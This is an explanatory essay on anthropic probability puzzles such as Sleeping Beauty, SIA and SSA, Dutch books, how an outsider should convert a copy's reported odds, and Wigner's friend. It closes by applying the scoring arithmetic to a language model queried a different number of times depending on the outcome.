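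*Sleeping Beauty: an Accuracy-based Approach* (2025), a forum post, compares three ways to combine penalties when the experiment is repeated: summing all the penalties, summing each experiment's average, and averaging over all the wakings in all the experiments. Under the last method, the best report is the expected share of reports that come from heads experiments, which changes with the number of experiments. With one experiment, it is 50 per cent. With two, both coins land heads with probability 1/4, and only one does with probability 1/2, in which case one report in ten comes from heads. The expected share is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/10, or 30 per cent. With ten experiments it is about 12 per cent, and it approaches 10 per cent as the number grows.

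### The same choice in bets

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) reaches a similar pair of answers without assigning probabilities to the copies. Suppose each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Before the toss, the person who may be copied decides the highest price x that every copy should pay, and the copies stick to that plan. This requires only the coin's probability, which nobody disputes.

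If she adds up the copies' gains, the expected result is ½ × 9(1 − x) − ½x = 4.5 − 5x, so the copies should buy at any price below 90 pence. If she cares about the average gain per copy, the expected result is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so they should buy only below 50 pence. Armstrong's own example has two copies after tails, which gives limits of 67 and 50 pence.

The average also depends on who else she includes. With one bystander who neither gains nor loses, the average gain after tails is 9(1 − x)/10 and the average loss after heads is x/2. These are equal at a price of 64 pence, which corresponds to the 35.7 per cent probability that SSA gives heads when the reference class contains one other person. In Armstrong's framework, the choice of reference class corresponds to a choice about whose welfare matters, whereas it looked arbitrary as a rule for belief.

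The most a selfish copy should pay can be either 90 pence or 50 pence, depending on whom she counts as herself. Suppose nine named individuals all exist after tails, but only one of them, chosen at random, exists after heads. An individual who cares only about her own body expects to lose the price x in just one out of nine cases of heads, so she should pay up to 90 pence. If she regards whoever exists after heads as herself, she loses x every time the coin lands heads, so she should pay at most 50 pence.

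An outsider therefore cannot tell what a copy believes about the coin from the price it would pay for the coupon. The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed in 2010 that this price also depends on the copy's decision theory. A *causal* decision theorist counts only what its own act causes. An *evidential* decision theorist also counts what the act is evidence for, and a copy that buys has good evidence that the identical copies buy too. The table gives the highest price for the coupon, assuming that a copy values money equally whichever copy receives it.

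| Copy's belief | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Tails has probability 1/2 | 50p | 90p |
| Tails has probability 9/10 | 90p | 98.8p |

Briggs argued that the two combinations that lead to 90 pence are safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. The other two combinations are vulnerable to one. For example, suppose a causal decision theorist assigns tails a probability of one half. Before the toss, she accepts an even £2 bet on tails. Each of her copies will later sell a tails coupon for 51 pence. After heads, she loses £2 and gains 51 pence, a net loss of £1.49. After tails, she wins £2, but nine copies each lose 49 pence, a net loss of £2.41.

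An evidential decision theorist who gives tails a probability of nine tenths has the opposite problem. Her copies will buy the coupon for 98 pence. If she also makes an even 50-pence bet on heads before the toss, she loses 48 pence in total after heads and 32 pence after tails.

The evidential combination may not be safe in every variant. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a case in which evidential decision theorists lose whether they answer one half or one third. The case works only if an act can be evidence about what the agent does in situations where her information is different but symmetric, such as seeing heads on one day and tails on another.

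### What the arrival of a report tells the outsider

The outsider's own belief in heads starts at one half. Every copy would send the same number whichever way the coin landed, so he can't learn anything about the coin from the number. Only the arrival of a report can be evidence. By Bayes' rule, he has to compare how likely that arrival was after heads and after tails.

| What happens | Chance after heads | Chance after tails | His probability of heads |
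|---|---|---|---|
| He receives the one report that the experimenters always forward | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| He opens room 1 and finds a copy | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| He opens one of the nine rooms at random and finds a copy | 1/9 | 1 | 10% |
| He opens room 5 and finds a copy | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| He receives reports from nine different copies | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, an empty room would have proved that the coin landed heads. He had a 5/9 chance of finding a copy, and 5/9 × 10 per cent plus 4/9 × 100 per cent is 50 per cent, so his possible later beliefs average out to his original one.

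Reports can also go missing. Suppose every copy posts its report, each letter arrives with probability r independently of the others, and the outsider receives exactly one. The chance of this is r after heads and 9r(1 − r)⁸ after tails, so the likelihood ratio in favour of tails is 9(1 − r)⁸. If only 1 per cent of letters arrive, the outsider should give heads a probability of about 11 per cent, because a letter is more likely to get through when nine are sent than when one is. If half of them arrive, he should give heads 97 per cent, because after tails he would probably have received several. The two effects cancel when about 24 per cent of letters arrive.

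### Converting a copy's odds

Suppose the outsider always receives exactly one report, and the copies follow SIA. Their odds on heads are the ordinary odds multiplied by n_H / n_T. To recover the ordinary odds, he multiplies by the inverse:

outside odds of heads = reported odds × (copies if tails) / (copies if heads)

A report of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 gives even odds.

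The conversion is more useful when the copies know something about the coin. Suppose every copy sees the same note saying "heads", from a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time. The note has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the copies' odds of heads are 4 to 9, and they report a probability of 31 per cent. A reader who used this figure without converting it would think tails more likely. After the conversion, the odds of heads are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

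An outsider who found the copy by opening a random room should not convert its report. His own odds are 1 to 9 before he hears about the note and 4 to 9 afterwards, so the copy's number is already right for him. If he does not know which rule the copies follow, he can ask them what they would report without the note.

He also must not multiply equal reports, as the product rule would. Suppose that after heads the experimenters photocopy the single report eight times, so that he receives nine slips marked 10 per cent whichever way the coin landed. With a prior of 50 per cent, the product rule treats each slip as 9-to-1 evidence for tails and puts the odds against heads at 387 million to 1. But he should stay at one half, because he would receive the same slips either way. If the slips had come from nine different copies, tails would be certain, but only because of the number of copies, whatever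 they reported.

### When the copy and the outsider meet

So far, the outsider and the copy have had different information. Suppose he opens a random door, finds a copy, and the two tell each other everything they can. He now gives heads a probability of 10 per cent. Because he chooses among nine rooms, a copy has a one-in-nine chance of a visit whether the result is heads or tails, so the visit doesn't change the copy's probability for heads. A copy that follows SIA stays at 10 per cent and agrees with him. A copy that follows SSA, with only copies in its reference class, stays at 50 per cent and disagrees with him.

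*Agreement on anthropics* explains the pattern. Under SIA, two people talking to each other both weight each possibility by the number of such conversations it contains, so they agree. Under SSA, the conversation itself can create a disagreement.

The same thing happens when the experimenters forward one report and tell the copy that wrote it. Its report was certain to be forwarded after heads, but had only a one-in-nine chance after tails. A copy that follows SIA therefore moves from 1-to-9 odds on heads to even odds, which agrees with the outsider. When he converts its report, he makes the same update the copy would make on learning that its report had been forwarded. A copy that follows SSA moves from 50 to 90 per cent on heads, while the outsider stays at 50.

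John Pittard, in *When Beauties Disagree* (2015), accepts such disagreements as a consequence of answering one half. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) describes him as holding that the context may be "robustly perspectival", so that two people should believe different things even though they have the same evidence and can communicate freely. In the room example, the copy can argue that it was equally likely to be visited after heads or tails. The visitor, however, was nine times as likely to find a copy after tails. The post *Sleeping Beauty: Is Disagreement While Sharing All Information Possible in Anthropic Problems?* similarly defends the disagreement by separating first-person reasoning from that of an impartial observer.

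Counting the meetings supports the visitor's answer. In a thousand experiments, about 500 coins land heads, and he finds a copy in about 56 of those. He finds a copy in all of the other 500 or so, which land tails, so about 10 per cent of the meetings follow heads. People who answer one half usually object to such counts by saying that we should count experiments rather than copies, but that objection does not work here because no experiment contains more than one meeting.

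The disagreement can also cost the pair money, as Conitzer points out about Pittard's case. If both bet according to their beliefs, a bookmaker can sell the copy, for 45 pence, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed heads, and buy an identical coupon from the visitor for 15 pence. The payouts cancel, so the bookmaker keeps 30 pence however the coin landed.

The *Halfer Rule* is one way to keep the answer of one half and avoid this disagreement. It removes the possible worlds that the evidence rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, however many copies they contain. If each world specifies which room the visitor opens, a visited copy gives heads 10 per cent, as the visitor does. But a copy that nobody has visited by the end of visiting time gives heads (8/9) / (8/9 + 1), or 47 per cent, because some copy is unvisited in eight ninths of the heads worlds and in all the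 tails worlds. A copy that starts at 50 per cent can therefore predict that its probability of heads will fall whether or not anyone comes.

Conitzer's own example shows the same fault with two coins. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and sees a different fair coin each day without knowing which day it is. Suppose today's coin shows heads. Her probability that the two coins match should still be one half. But under the Halfer Rule she rules out only the world with two tails. The coins match in one of the three equally likely worlds left, so her answer becomes one third. She would also answer one third if she saw tails, and in either case she returns to one half once she learns what day it is.

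Treating her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings in the actual world gives the right answer of one half, but Conitzer notes that this brings back Pittard's disagreement. People who answer one half therefore still need a general rule that avoids both problems. SIA avoids both, but it faces the presumptuous philosopher objection.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Some disagreements between copies are easier to accept because no outsider could check who is right. Discussions of a 1961 thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner raise a related question. Wigner's friend observes the result of a quantum measurement inside a closed laboratory. Quantum theory seems to let Wigner, who is outside, describe the friend as in a combination of states with different results, even though the friend has seen only one result.

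Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that much of this puzzle also arises without quantum theory, when people are duplicated in a classical world. They call the common feature *Restriction A*, meaning that a physical theory cannot always provide a joint probability distribution for what all the observers involved will see. One consequence is that the person concerned can privately check some predictions that a group cannot.

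The coin experiment contains both kinds of prediction. Anyone can settle a bet on how the coin landed by looking at it. But if someone about to be copied bets that "I will wake in room 3" and the coin lands tails, nine people wake who all remember making the bet, and one of them is in room 3. An outsider who knows every physical fact still cannot say whether the bet won.

Conitzer uses this difference against Pittard. Caspar Hare describes two people who each think of themselves as the one with present experiences. No neutral person could settle a bet between them, so they may both be right from their own points of view. A neutral person could easily settle the bets in Pittard's case, and also a bet on the coin. A perspectival defence is therefore less convincing for a disagreement about heads than for one about which copy somebody will be.

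### Position and evidence

The number of copies affects what a copy believes about its situation, but it does not determine how much evidence the copies provide. Under SIA, a copy multiplies its odds by n_H / n_T once. Only evidence about the coin adds further factors, and evidence that several copies share counts once, not once per copy.

To see both effects together, suppose there are two copies after heads and eighteen after tails. The ratio is still one to nine, but the experimenters can now always forward two reports, chosen at random. Each copy runs an independent test of the coin that is right 80 per cent of the time. Both copies whose reports are forwarded got "heads". Under SIA, each copy's odds on heads are 1/9 × 4, or 4 to 9, so it reports a 31 per cent chance of heads.

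| How the outsider combines the two reports | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the reported odds, 4/9 × 4/9 | 16% |
| Converts each report, then multiplies the two test results, 4 × 4 | 94% |
| Does the same, but learns that both copies saw a single shared test | 80% |

The first method counts the ratio of copies twice as evidence for tails. The ratio does not belong in the outsider's calculation, because he was certain to receive two reports. The second method is right if the tests were separate. If there was only one test, the second report repeats the first, and he should count the result only once. In either case there are eighteen copies after tails, and each copy is right to account for that in its own odds.

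### A model scored once per run

The same arithmetic applies when the number of runs of an ordinary language model depends on the outcome it has to predict. The following is derived from the scoring rules above, not from experiments.

Suppose a computer service has a fault on one day in ten. A program asks a model for the probability that there is a fault today. On a normal day the program asks once, but on a fault day it asks nine times, once for each of nine customer complaints. All the requests have the same wording, so the model can't tell them apart.

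Over 1,000 days, there will be about 100 fault days and 900 normal days, with a total of 900 runs on each kind of day. If the operator trains the model on the Brier score of every run, a report of 50 per cent has the lowest expected penalty. If the operator instead averages the penalties within each day, so that each of the nine runs on a fault day has a weight of one ninth, a report of 10 per cent does. Anyone who trains a model on its Brier score, as Turtel and colleagues did, has to choose between these weightings. When every question gets the same number of runs, both weightings give the same report.

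The useful number depends on what the operator does with it. If each run handles one customer's request, 50 per cent is right, because half of all requests arrive on fault days. If an engineer reads one report each day to decide whether to check the servers, 50 per cent is far too high. She can correct it by multiplying the odds of a fault by the number of runs on a normal day and dividing by the number on a fault day. Even odds then become 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent.

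A calibration check has the same ambiguity, because it can be scored over runs or over days. A model that always reports a 50 per cent chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated over runs, since half of them occur on fault days, but it badly overestimates the chance of a fault when scored over days. An evaluator who samples runs could therefore disagree with one who samples days about the same model.

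The best report may also depend on how the training software groups the runs. If the software processes a few days at a time and divides each group's total penalty by the number of runs in that group, the best report will lie between the two answers, as it did when the coin experiment was repeated only a few times. Here the two answers are 10 and 50 per cent, and larger groups would move the best report closer to 50.

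Each fault day counts nine times in the 50 per cent target but is only one observation of how often faults happen, like a test question that a model answers nine times. The standard error of the share of runs on fault days is therefore about 2.6 percentage points, not the 1.2 that 1,800 independent runs would give.

An operator could test the derivation by training two versions of one model on the same records, one scored by run and one by day. If training reaches the lowest expected penalty, the first should report about 50 per cent and the second about 10 per cent. The requests would have to be identical, because any clue about the number of complaints, such as a queue number or the time of day, would let the model tell fault days from normal ones.
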